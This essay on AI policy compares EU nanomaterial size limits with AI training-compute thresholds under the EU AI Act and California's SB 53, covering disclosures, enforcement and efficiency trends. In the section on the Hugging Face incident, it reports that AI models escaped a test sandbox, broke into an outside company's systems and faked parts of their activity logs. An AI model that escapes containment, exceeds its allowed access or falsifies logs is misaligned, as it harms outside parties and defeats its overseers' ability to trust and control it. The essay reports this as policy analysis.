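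These limits fit the 2008 mouse experiment better than the 100 nm line does. They cover the harmful 165 nm tubes, which are too wide to count as nanomaterials, and exclude the thin, tangled ones that the 100 nm line includes. Toxicologists could set such precise limits because they had studied nanotubes for more than fifteen years, and nobody knows that much about most powders.

Some workplace safety experts concluded early on that workplace law did not need to define nanomaterials as a uniform class. Packroff (2020) argues this in *Do we need a legal definition for "nanomaterials"*, a position paper from Germany's Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health. The institute has since been considering an EU restriction on carcinogenic fibres that are long, thin and persistent in the body, whatever they are made of.

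### A review that took eight years

The Commission had promised a review by December 2014. It began the review in 2013 with a consultation and a workshop, and in 2015 its in-house scientists published the last of three reports, which gave options for change. The Commission did not consult on specific amendments until 2021, and it adopted the new text in June 2022, seven and a half years late.

The size range stayed at 1 to 100 nm and the threshold at 50 percent. The main changes, as the European Commission describes them, were these:

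- A nanomaterial now "consists of" solid particles, where the old text had said "contains" particles. Droplets and bubbles are excluded, and so is a product that merely has a nanomaterial as an ingredient.
- Fullerenes, graphene and single-wall carbon nanotubes are no longer listed by name. The text instead includes any fibre or plate less than 1 nm thick if it is more than 100 nm long or wide, whatever it is made of. A fullerene has neither shape, so single fullerenes are no longer covered.
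- Surface area can now only rule a material out, and can no longer show that it is a nanomaterial.
- Laws can no longer lower the 50 percent threshold while keeping the definition.

The last change met the strongest opposition, particularly from non-governmental organisations. The Commission replied that regulators could still act on materials with fewer nanoscale particles, as long as they didn't call them nanomaterials. That is true in principle, and EFSA's work on silicon dioxide is an example. But regulators must then write separate rules for materials their definition leaves out, and not every agency has done so.

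Most of the other changes tidied up the text. The Commission said that the new definition would "not significantly alter determinations already made" (quoted in CosmeticOBS, *The European Commission publishes its new Recommendation on the definition of nanomaterials*, 2022). After eight years of work, it kept the two numbers that people had disputed most in 2011, without finding any new scientific reason for them.

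The Commission's staff admit that during the delay, lawmakers were slower to adopt the definition in other laws because it had known weaknesses and might soon be revised. American states have been less cautious about compute. New York and Illinois copied California's threshold of 10^26 within a year, even though a yearly review could change it.

### Parliament and the sector laws

The Commission expected each sector to replace its old definition with the 2022 text. In food law the Commission can make that change itself, but the European Parliament can veto it and has done so twice.

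The Commission first tried to bring food labelling into line with the 2011 definition in December 2013. It also wanted to exempt additives already on the EU's approved lists, arguing that a "nano" label might make shoppers think they were new. The exemption would have covered E171. Parliament rejected the measure in March 2014, mainly because of the exemption.

In March 2024 the Commission tried again, this time to put the 2022 definition into the novel foods law. Parliament objected in April because its members were concerned that a 50 percent threshold would exclude foods in which a large minority of the particles were nanoscale. According to the OECD document, the food definition remains unchanged.

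Parliament's concern was reasonable, because a 50 percent threshold would have put a typical batch of E171 outside the definition. But the vaguer wording Parliament kept had not led to "nano" labels on foods containing it either. A clear threshold of, say, 10 percent might have served Parliament's aim better than either text.

In cosmetics law, by contrast, the Commission proposed in July 2025 to abolish the duty to notify it of cosmetics containing nanomaterials, in a package to simplify chemicals rules. The National Law Review's *Chemicals Omnibus VI* (2026) reports that the governments and Parliament's environment committee restored the duty. A compromise in June 2026 kept notification before sale but dropped the requirement to give it six months ahead, according to Indian Chemical News' *EU strikes deal to overhaul chemicals, cosmetics and fertilisers rules*.

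Parliament gave its final approval on 22 October 2026, by 477 votes to 59, according to Premium Beauty News (2026). The governments gave theirs in November, according to The Brussels Times' *EU governments back new packaging laws to balance market ease and safety* (2026). The Commission will still learn which nanomaterials are in cosmetics, but companies will no longer have to give it six months to raise doubts before a product goes on sale.

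That package dealt with notification. The European Parliament's *Simplification of certain requirements and procedures for chemical products (Omnibus VI)*, a summary of the committees' amendments, does not mention a new definition of a nanomaterial. The Commission has been considering the 2022 text for a separate, broader revision of the cosmetics law. If the Commission adopts that text unchanged, the law would cover soluble and natural materials for the first time, but a powder with 20 percent nanoscale particles would clearly fall outside it.

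The Commission also planned to update the definition in REACH, as part of a wider revision it intended to propose in December 2025. That revision would address the grouping of similar nanoforms and customers who make new ones, the two problems that companies and the German authorities had argued about. In mid-2025, three years after adopting its revised definition, the Commission reported that, among the main sector laws, the update for food had been rejected and two others were still planned.

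## What have the compute thresholds caught and missed so far?

Compute thresholds have a much shorter record than the size threshold for nanomaterials, which has been in law long enough to lead to registers, bans and court judgments. The duties for the largest AI models began in August 2025 in Europe and in January 2026 in California, and much of what companies file under them is confidential.

The most important evidence so far is Anthropic's disclosure on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some at the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. That is below the threshold that California, New York and Illinois all use.

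### Europe's first sixteen months

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission couldn't fine a company for ignoring them until a year later. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on sale before August 2025.

Developers notify the Commission, not the public, when a model crosses 10^25 operations. It is hard to find an official count of these notifications, or any record of a company persuading the Commission that a model above the line poses no systemic risk. Epoch AI, which tracks models from outside, had identified more than 30 worldwide by June 2025 that it believed were above 10^25. A year earlier, Heim and Koessler could name only four. The figure of 30 may be too high, since Anthropic has said that outsiders overestimated its models' compute, and some of the 30 may never have been on sale in the EU.

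Many large developers chose to meet their duties through a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Under its safety chapter, a company writes a framework for managing severe risks and sends the Commission's AI Office a report on each covered model. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that refuses must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

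The Act's threshold has stayed at 10^25 FLOP. It should catch more of the advanced models than California's does because it is ten times lower. Its clearest miss is probably DeepSeek-R1, which matched GPT-4.5 with far less training compute. The lower threshold also covers models of little interest, such as Inflection-2, which was officially above 10^25 in 2024. If a company released Inflection-2 today, the Act would presume that it posed systemic risk, although it is years behind the frontier.

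### Who falls under the California law

California keeps no public list of the companies SB 53 covers. Unlike New York and Illinois, it also doesn't require large developers to file a statement identifying themselves. National Law Review advises companies to do their own "threshold analysis" to find out whether the law covers them.

Outsiders have had to guess which companies SB 53 covers. *SB 53 FAQs*, written in 2025 about an earlier draft of the bill, named OpenAI and xAI as the only developers publicly known to have trained a model above the compute threshold. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* put the number of companies affected at "only a handful". Anthropic published a compliance framework for the law in December 2025, so it evidently considers itself covered.

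It is also hard to say what these companies filed in the first year. They publish their risk frameworks and the reports that accompany new models, but incident reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from public records laws, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). The office will publish only a yearly summary that doesn't name companies, and the first is due in 2027. Large developers also send the office assessments of the risks from models they use internally, according to the law firm O'Melveny.

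This frustrated some legislators. At a hearing on 10 August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to the local news site Mission Local. Her complaint was about missing information and doesn't show that any company broke the law.

*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports a more specific accusation, made in September by the Midas Project, a watchdog group. OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for the danger of losing control of a model, and the group said the company had not done so for its latest releases. SB 53 holds large developers to their own frameworks, so breaking such a commitment could lead to a fine, which only the attorney general can seek.

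The accusation also shows how SB 53 is enforced. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by ARI, an advocacy group that wants stricter rules, predicted that the state would have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions. An earlier draft of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, the bill's backers dropped that requirement in response to opposition.

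When companies failed to register their nanomaterials, the European Chemicals Agency could compare the number of registrations it received with the number it expected. Nobody outside the California government can make that comparison for SB 53, because neither the number of filings nor the number of companies that should file is public.

### What Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that some of the models trained with less than 10^26 operations had pushed the frontier of what AI can do, IT之家 reports. "In many cases they used considerably less", Anthropic wrote, as quoted by backslashN. The totals include post-training, which SB 53 also counts.

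This is much stronger evidence against the 10^26 line than critics had in 2024. Sara Hooker and Cohere could cite small models that beat larger ones, but most of those comparisons were between models far from the frontier. Anthropic is a leading developer and was describing its own current products.

Anthropic didn't give a total for any model or say which ones were below the line. "Considerably less" could mean 5 × 10^25 operations, well above Europe's threshold, or 5 × 10^24, below it. The statement also covers only models that the company has released.

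"Most" leaves room for the largest Claude models to be above 10^26, and they may well be. In the thread that backslashN started, Vladimir Nesov wrote that the statement was consistent with higher totals for Mythos and Fable, the company's biggest models, and probably for Opus 5.5. He guessed that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 were below the line. A calculation on the LessWrong page *My picture of the present in AI* had put Mythos at about 10^27. It assumed roughly 200,000 H100 chips running for three months at 40 percent of their top 8-bit speed:

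200,000 × (2 × 10^15) × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10^6 seconds) ≈ 1.2 × 10^27

That is an estimate of what a company with that many chips could have done, not evidence of what Anthropic did. Nesov's discussion after the disclosure used a lower figure for Fable 5.0, 3 × 10^26, which would still be three times California's threshold. If these guesses are roughly right, the threshold still catches Anthropic's largest models and misses the next largest.

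The disclosure also does not cover other companies, though McCandlish said Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than they do. If so, a competitor would need more operations to build an equally capable model and would be more likely to exceed a compute threshold. The threshold would then be most likely to cover the least efficient developers, an odd result for a law about dangerous capabilities.

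Brookings mentions a worry that companies might keep their training compute just below 10^26 to avoid the law. The disclosure gives this little support. A developer trying to avoid the law would have reason to train just below the threshold, but many of these models apparently used far less compute. According to the note that Willison reproduces, Anthropic expected early in 2025 that "future models will be much bigger". Better methods seem to have made many of the bigger runs unnecessary.

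Anthropic had some reason to publicise its efficiency. It had gone public about two weeks earlier, in an offering that *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls record-breaking, and investors like to hear that a company gets more from its chips than its rivals do. But the disclosure also gave lawmakers a reason to regulate more of its models. McCandlish said, too, that publishing the information put Anthropic at a competitive disadvantage, which he thought was worth accepting.

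### Duties on models and duties on developers

"Frontier model" ordinarily means one of the most capable models, but California law defines it as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. A Claude model that advanced the state of the art might therefore fall outside the legal definition.

How much this matters to a company depends on whether any of its models exceeds the compute threshold. SB 53 imposes duties on developers, but most of those duties concern only their frontier models.

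| Duty under SB 53 | Does it reach a covered developer's models below 10^26? |
|---|---|
| Publish a report with a new model | no |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | no |
| Publish and follow a risk framework (large developers) | not required |
| Send the state assessments of risk from internal use (large developers) | no |
| Not retaliate against safety staff who report catastrophic dangers | the duty falls on the company as a whole |

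Suppose a large developer has trained one model with 3 × 10^26 operations and four others with 5 × 10^25 each. SB 53 requires it to have a risk framework and gives its safety staff legal protection. But it can release the four smaller models without the reports the law requires for the large one, and the law wouldn't require it to tell the Office of Emergency Services if one of the smaller models contributed to a disaster. A second developer, whose five models each took 8 × 10^25 operations, has no duties under SB 53, even if its models are better.

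A company in the first position can narrow the gap by writing a framework that covers all its models, but the public then depends on the company choosing to do so. New York and Illinois use the same definition of a frontier model, so their laws do little to close the gap.

In Anthropic's case, SB 53 probably still identifies the right company, because one very large model is enough, but it doesn't cover most of what Anthropic released in 2026. Before the disclosure, it was reasonable to think that a law covering a leading developer would also cover its important models, since they would all be large.

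### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI models escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly, but according to state officials, SB 53 didn't require the company to report it. People have given two reasons for that.

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state's Office of Emergency Services, told the August hearing that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for a report, which depends on the type of incident. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the law covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. According to Skadden, the law also covers a model that deceives its developer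 to subvert its controls, if this increases catastrophic risk. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that legislators weakened the bill after the technology industry lobbied them.

McCandlish says the Hugging Face incident fell outside the law's scope because the law relied only on the 10^26 compute threshold. He attributes this finding to a review of AI safety law that California published in November.

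Both reasons could be correct. SB 53 requires a report only if an incident involves a frontier model and is one of the listed types, so an incident that fails either test doesn't have to be reported. OpenAI hasn't published how much compute it used to train the models involved. If none of them had crossed 10^26 operations, the incident would not have been reportable, whatever its type.

The difference affects what lawmakers should change. If Snow is right about the type of incident, a lower compute threshold would not have made this one reportable, and if McCandlish is right about compute, a wider list of incidents wouldn't have been enough either. The state's reading is open to some dispute, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking and, as KQED points out, didn't tell the models to leave their environment. Mission Local reports that the agents faked parts of their own activity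 logs, so the incident might have counted as deception if the exclusion for tests didn't apply. That category requires an increase in catastrophic risk but no actual harm.

Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, told Mission Local that the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the incident. He was running for Congress at the time, partly on his record on AI. His claim is a plausible answer to Snow, since SB 1047 defined safety incidents more broadly. But it doesn't answer McCandlish well, because SB 1047 used the same 10^26 threshold and added a cost test, so any model too small for SB 53 would normally have been too small for SB 1047.

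### California's November review

Governor Newsom released the review on 18 November 2026. The state's Government Operations Agency wrote it after consulting the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) justifies the review by citing "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside systems.

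The announcement puts four proposals at the top:

- baseline safety standards set by the state for all AI developers;
- continuing oversight by independent third parties;
- authority for the state to order an emergency shutdown;
- authority to cap the use of AI to design more powerful AI.

None of the four is a new compute threshold. McCandlish's account is more specific about compute than the governor's list, but it comes from a company that was already campaigning to lower the threshold, so there is reason to treat his summary of the review with some care. Anthropic's own training figures still make his general point believable, whatever the review found.

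The first proposal could make the compute threshold less important. If "all AI developers" is meant literally, the state would no longer need the 10^26-operation threshold to decide who must meet the standards. Legislators may well write a narrower rule. The review also recommends wider incident reporting, which directly addresses Snow's reason for leaving out the Hugging Face intrusion.

In 2024, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports that he was now promoting the same idea.

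His recommendations don't change the law by themselves. A separate yearly report on whether to update the definition of a frontier model is due by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to put SB 53 into practice, lists the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risk for years.

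### Who wants a lower line

Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53. McCandlish said in December that since June 2026 the company has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for models from large developers.

Anthropic's best argument for a lower threshold is its own record, because if most of a leading developer's new models are below 10^26, the current threshold can't track the frontier as legislators intended. A threshold of 10^25 would match Europe's, so companies that sell there already have to know whether their models are above it. The proposal is limited to large developers, so a start-up that trained one big model would be exempt. Anthropic would be covered, and it expects a lower threshold to affect it more than most other developers because its efficient training has kept more of its models out of scope.

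Anthropic has interests here too, even though that last point makes the proposal look generous. It already has the lawyers and safety staff to meet the extra duties, while smaller rivals would have to hire them once their revenue made them "large". Anthropic also sells itself as the careful company, so it gains when the law requires some of what it already does.

David Sacks, a venture investor who has advised President Trump on AI, attacked the lower number in October in response to a draft federal bill that he said Anthropic had written. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he accepted that some of the ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies" but warned that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

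The word "eventually" matters because a training run of a given size gets cheaper over time. Jack Clark estimated in early 2024 that a run of 10^25 operations cost $10.4 million. If the computation a dollar buys doubles every two years, the same run cost about $4 million by the time Sacks wrote. A start-up that has raised $30 million could pay for that, and within a few years many more start-ups could. A fixed threshold of 10^25 operations with no test of company size would therefore cover a growing number of firms that are far from the frontier.

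His objection is much weaker against the version McCandlish described. Under a revenue test like California's, with its $500 million threshold, a start-up with sales of $20 million could train a model with 3 × 10^25 operations without becoming a large developer. "Most of Silicon Valley" is also an exaggeration, because most software companies build on someone else's model and never train one of that size. As an investor in start-ups, Sacks has an obvious interest in keeping them exempt from the law, just as Anthropic has an interest in rules it can afford to follow.

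A revenue test has its own weakness, which neither side dwells on, because a well-funded laboratory with no product to sell may have almost no revenue and still train a very capable model. Under Anthropic's version, that laboratory would be covered only by whatever threshold applies to everyone else.

In August 2026, after the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI asked for a different change, saying that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The company had opposed the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The best reason to listen to OpenAI is that it had just seen first-hand a serious incident that the law didn't require it to report.

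OpenAI also needed to repair its reputation. The attorney general had announced an investigation into the intrusion, and supporting a stronger law is an easy way to look responsible while legislators are still deciding its terms. Within a month, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of not meeting its existing commitments under SB 53.

Expanding safeguards and lowering the threshold are separate changes, but each makes the other more controversial. SB 53 requires little of small developers, so covering a few too many of them would do limited harm. If California adds compulsory outside testing and shutdown plans, a start-up covered by mistake would face much larger costs, and Sacks's objection would be harder to dismiss.

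## How fast does a compute threshold go out of date, and who can change it?

A 100 nm particle has the same surface area in 2026 as it had in 2011, so a size threshold can stay in law for decades without changing its meaning. A compute threshold can't. Developers keep finding better data and training methods, so 10^26 operations buy a more capable model each year, and matching last year's model takes fewer operations. If efficiency improves by a factor *g* a year, a capability that once took *C* operations will, after *t* years, take

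*C* / *g*^*t*

Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in models trained with ten times as much compute as the legal threshold. Developers could build the same ability below the threshold after about 15 months if efficiency improves sixfold a year, or about 25 months if it improves threefold. After three years of sixfold improvement, an ability that originally took 10^26 operations would take about 5 × 10^23, a twentieth of the European threshold.

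### How fast training becomes more efficient

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at the sixfold figure by combining results from 38 tests into a single capability score for each of 179 models. They then assumed that

score = *k* × ln(*F*) + *b*

where *F* is the number of training operations, *k* is how much extra compute helps, and *b* is the quality of the developer's methods and data. To find *k*, they compared models that Meta had trained in the same way at different sizes, and got an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models of each period, *b* rose by about 0.297 a year. A developer can use that improvement to save compute instead of raising the score, and the saving is a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

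A developer that keeps its training compute constant, for example at exactly 10^26 operations, gains about 0.3 points a year on the same scale, roughly half the 0.56-point gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

The value of *k* is the weak point because it comes from only twelve models, all made by Meta. The Llama 2 models alone imply a fourfold improvement a year and the Llama 3.1 models a twentyfold one, and the team couldn't explain the difference. The full range for *k* runs from no improvement to fiftyfold a year. The central estimate rose to ninefold a year when the team looked at the models that got the most out of their compute instead of the most capable ones.

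*The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of test performance had been falling five- to tenfold a year. Looking only at open models and removing the effect of cheaper hardware, it attributed about threefold a year to better algorithms. That figure describes the cost of running models, but training may improve at a different rate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of twofold to sixfold a year for training, based on a 2024 study.

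Anson Ho, who led the sixfold study, has since raised the estimate. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Ho's best guess is tenfold a year once post-training is included, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". Developers rarely publish their training compute, tests become too easy within a year or two, and some statistical models assume that all labs are equally efficient at any one time.

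The highest recent figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by MIRI, an AI safety research institute. The paper tracks the least compute that any model has needed to reach each level of capability.

| Yearly improvement | Who gives this figure | How long a tenfold margin lasts | Compute needed after three years for what took 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | low end of Epoch AI's range | 40 months | 1.3 × 10^25 |
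| 3-fold | *The Price of Progress* | 25 months | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues | 15 months | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI's best guess | 12 months | 1 × 10^23 |
| 60-fold | MIRI | 7 months | 4.6 × 10^20 |

A regulator probably needs a measure closer to MIRI's than to the others, because it needs to know when *anyone* can reach a capability with less compute than the threshold. The first company to follow a leader can often do so with little compute, by training a "distilled" model on the output of the leader's model, the "teacher". Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate. The European rules cover these models but don't count the compute used to train the teacher, so capabilities may slip below the legal threshold faster than sixfold a year suggests. But small models can also be trained to do well on particular tests, which makes them look closer to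 the leaders than they are.

The formula also assumes that efficiency improves equally at every scale, which may be wrong. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared transformers, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. At 10^15 operations, the improvements it tested together cut the compute needed by a factor of about 8. Extrapolating the same trends to 10^23 operations gives a factor of more than 20,000. The switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and data account for nearly all of that larger reduction.

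If improvements like these help large runs most, the compute needed for an ability will fall quickly at first, then more slowly as the runs get smaller. The last row of the table is therefore hard to believe. However, the experiments behind this finding used at most 10^18 operations and didn't test better training data, which Epoch AI thinks may account for most of the progress.

The uncertainty about the rate matters less for timing than the wide ranges suggest. A tenfold margin lasts about two years at threefold a year and one year at tenfold, and both are short compared with the time most legislatures take to revise a law. The uncertainty matters much more for deciding where to set a new threshold, because the two rates give answers that differ by a factor of 37 after three years. Recent experience doesn't support the low end of the range. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic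 progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years, and most of that year's Claude models stayed below 10^26.

### Keeping up with capability or with the largest models

Lawmakers updating a compute threshold have to decide what to keep constant. If they want to keep covering models with the same capabilities, they should lower the threshold as training becomes more efficient, because a model that can help someone make a biological weapon is just as dangerous when it took less compute to train. But if they want to cover a steady number of companies, they should raise it. The compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so more companies will pass any fixed threshold.

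A threshold that starts at 10^26 and follows capability, falling by a factor of six each year, would be about 5 × 10^23 after three years. If it followed the largest runs instead, it would rise to about 10^28 over the same period, 27,000 times the threshold that follows capability.

Lowering the threshold that far would extend it to very small organisations. Jack Clark estimated that a run of 10^26 operations cost about $104 million in early 2024. At that rate, a run of 5 × 10^23 would have cost about half a million dollars, which many university departments could afford, and chips have become cheaper since.

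*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes the same problem for a possible treaty. If training efficiency improved threefold a year, training that took 10,000 H100 chips in 2022 would take about 1,000 two years later. Inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller clusters of chips, or start by watching far more clusters than they needed to.

Lawyers and commentators writing about California's law have mostly worried that it will cover too many companies. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes the law's yearly review as a safeguard against "scope creep", as cheaper computing lets more developers pass 10^26 operations. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* also recommends that the state keep updating its definition as the companies entering the market become more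 capable. Anthropic's proposed framework for national regulation (2026) instead notes that the compute needed to train dangerous models may fall.

Lowering a threshold to keep covering the same capability makes sense only if lawmakers know which capability they are worried about. The thresholds of 2023 and 2024 were set relative to GPT-4, which nobody had shown to be especially dangerous. A state that had kept lowering its threshold to cover models as good as GPT-4 would now be regulating a great many harmless ones. The formula becomes useful once testers find a capability that does need controls. If such a capability first appears in a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, and the compute needed to reach it falls sixfold a year, it will take 5 × 10^25 operations after one year and about 8 × 10^24, which is below Europe's threshold, after two.

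Raising the threshold to keep pace with the largest models makes more sense if the main danger comes from capabilities nobody has seen before. Testers and security teams get used to each new level of ability, and some of them can use the same models for defence. A hacking ability that is alarming in the first model to have it may be less alarming two years later, after companies have fixed the flaws it can find. This argument is weaker for biological weapons, because defences such as vaccines take years to develop and distribute.

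Leaving the threshold alone fails on both counts, because it covers more models every year while the models it misses also become more capable.

### How many models will cross the lines

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will exceed each threshold by the end of 2028. They started with the total compute available for AI, which they assumed would grow about 4.1-fold a year. This rate is a weighted average of a detailed forecast (3.4-fold) and the historical rate (6.3-fold), with the forecast given three times the weight.

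They then assumed that developers would spend 40 percent of this compute on training models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent on training models for release in 2027 and 2028. To divide it among models of different sizes, they used the pattern from 2017 to 2023, when models ten times as large received roughly ten times as much compute in total. In their simulations, the largest model each year takes between 5 and 50 percent of the training compute. They ran the simulation 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs.

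| By the end of | Models above 10^25: median (90 percent range) | Models above 10^26: median (90 percent range) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18 to 27) | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32 to 64) | 7 (3 to 11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51 to 119) | 24 (12 to 38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76 to 201) | 47 (27 to 81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) |

These are running totals of models released anywhere in the world, so the number any one law covers could be quite different. The AI Act, for example, doesn't cover a Chinese model that nobody offers in Europe, but it might cover a European company that heavily modifies a large model.

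Kumar and Manning tested their method on 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within the range they predicted. This is reassuring, but it was not a hard test, because they had fitted the method to data from the same years.

By April 2025, Epoch AI had counted about 30 models above the 10^25 threshold, six of them released in the previous two months. At that pace, the total would have reached about 55 by the end of the year, above the forecast's median but within its range.

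Kumar and Manning's forecast for 10^26 looks too high, although nobody has published a reliable count. Epoch AI knew of two models above that threshold in April 2025. A separate Epoch AI forecast, cited by the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025), predicted about ten by 2026, less than half of Kumar and Manning's median for the end of that year. Another law firm, Crowell & Moring, describes the 2026 total as "only a handful", which, if meant literally, is below even the bottom of Kumar and Manning's range.

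Anthropic's disclosure suggests two possible reasons. The forecast relies on outsiders' estimates of past training compute, and at least for Claude those estimates were too high. It also assumes developers will keep putting most of their training compute into very large models, as they did until 2023. A developer that can get a better model from a smaller run may prefer to use the rest of its compute for experiments or serving customers.

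If the count stays low, regulators will have fewer reports to read than they expected. But fewer reports would not mean that fewer models deserve attention, because the efficiency that keeps models below the threshold also makes them more capable.

Kumar and Manning also projected how many models released each year would be within a factor of ten of the largest model so far. Their median stays at 14 to 16 from 2025 to 2028, with a range of 6 to 35. A regulator that wanted a steady workload could therefore tie its threshold to the largest known run, but the threshold would rise about as fast as the compute used in that run.

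### The export limits on fast computers

The United States had already tried a numerical threshold for a fast-moving technology. During the 1990s, American companies needed a licence to sell fast computers to certain countries, partly because weapons designers could use them to simulate nuclear explosions. The government rated each computer's speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), whereas training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model.

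The table lists the limits that the White House announced for a group of about 50 countries that included China, India and Russia.

| Announced | Limit for military buyers (MTOPS) | Limit for civilian buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
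| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The military limit rose 95-fold in a little over six years. For almost four of those years it stayed the same, while ordinary computers caught up with it. In 1999 Apple advertised a new desktop computer as the first personal computer that the US government had classified as a weapon.

A 2,000 MTOPS computer could run the same weapons simulation in 2002 as in 1995. Officials raised the limit anyway, because so many companies around the world sold computers of that speed that the United States could no longer keep them from anyone. Computer makers were losing sales and pressed for higher limits, while no industry had a comparable interest in lower ones.

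The president had the power to change the limit but still struggled to keep it up to date. A 1997 law gave Congress 180 days to review any increase for these countries, so the military limit announced in July 1999 took effect only in January 2000, days before the White House announced the next one. Congress later shortened the wait to 60 days.

The controls also had two problems that changing the threshold could not solve. In December 2000 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported that the controls were ineffective because a buyer could link many slower computers, none of which needed a licence, into one powerful system. It also considered MTOPS an outdated measure of performance.

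In 2006 the Commerce Department replaced MTOPS with a measure called adjusted peak performance. It counts only high-precision floating-point arithmetic, the kind that scientific simulations need, and gives extra weight to the vector processors typical of supercomputers. The limit under this measure also had to be raised, from an initial 0.75 trillion weighted operations a second to 70 trillion by the early 2020s.

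AI developers have their own ways of getting more capability from less training compute, such as distillation and longer reasoning after training, and a lower compute threshold wouldn't necessarily cover the resulting models. The comparison is weaker for limits that are set too low. An export limit that was too low stopped companies from selling ordinary products, so there was strong pressure to raise it. A compute threshold that mostly requires reports does less harm when it is too low, so it can stay too low for longer.

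In January 2025, the same part of the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Framework, which placed export controls on the weights of certain AI models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The department could have raised or lowered that threshold, but the Trump administration abandoned the framework in May 2025, before the department had used that power.

### Who can move the line

| Rule | Who can change the compute number | Main limit on that power |
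|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Parliament or the member states' governments can veto a change |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | a state agency, every year | the law itself fixed a $100 million cost test |
| California SB 53 | the legislature, with a new law | the state's technology department can only make recommendations |

The AI Act lets the European Commission change the 10^25 threshold through a delegated act, a rule the Commission adopts itself using powers granted in a law. Parliament and the member states' governments then have three months to object, and either can extend this to six. The Commission's power to change the threshold lasts five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the governments oppose the renewal.

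The Act gives the Commission somewhat mixed instructions for updating the threshold. The Commission should amend it as, for example, algorithms improve and hardware becomes more efficient, so that the threshold reflects the state of the art. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold if the aim is to keep covering the same capabilities. But the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so improvements in those models are a reason to raise it.

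Parliament might veto a change to the threshold, since it has already blocked two delegated acts on nanomaterials in food. But as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points out, the Commission can designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk without changing the threshold, which the American state laws don't allow. That power helps only if the Commission learns about the model in time.

California's vetoed SB 1047 would have given a state agency more freedom to change the compute threshold. According to LegiPlex's *California 2023-2024 Regular Session*, the Government Operations Agency would have had to issue regulations updating the definition of a covered model by January 2027 and every year after. But the agency could not have changed the bill's separate $100 million cost test. As chips became cheaper, training runs would have needed more compute to meet that test, so the agency could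 have raised the compute threshold but would have had little room to lower it.

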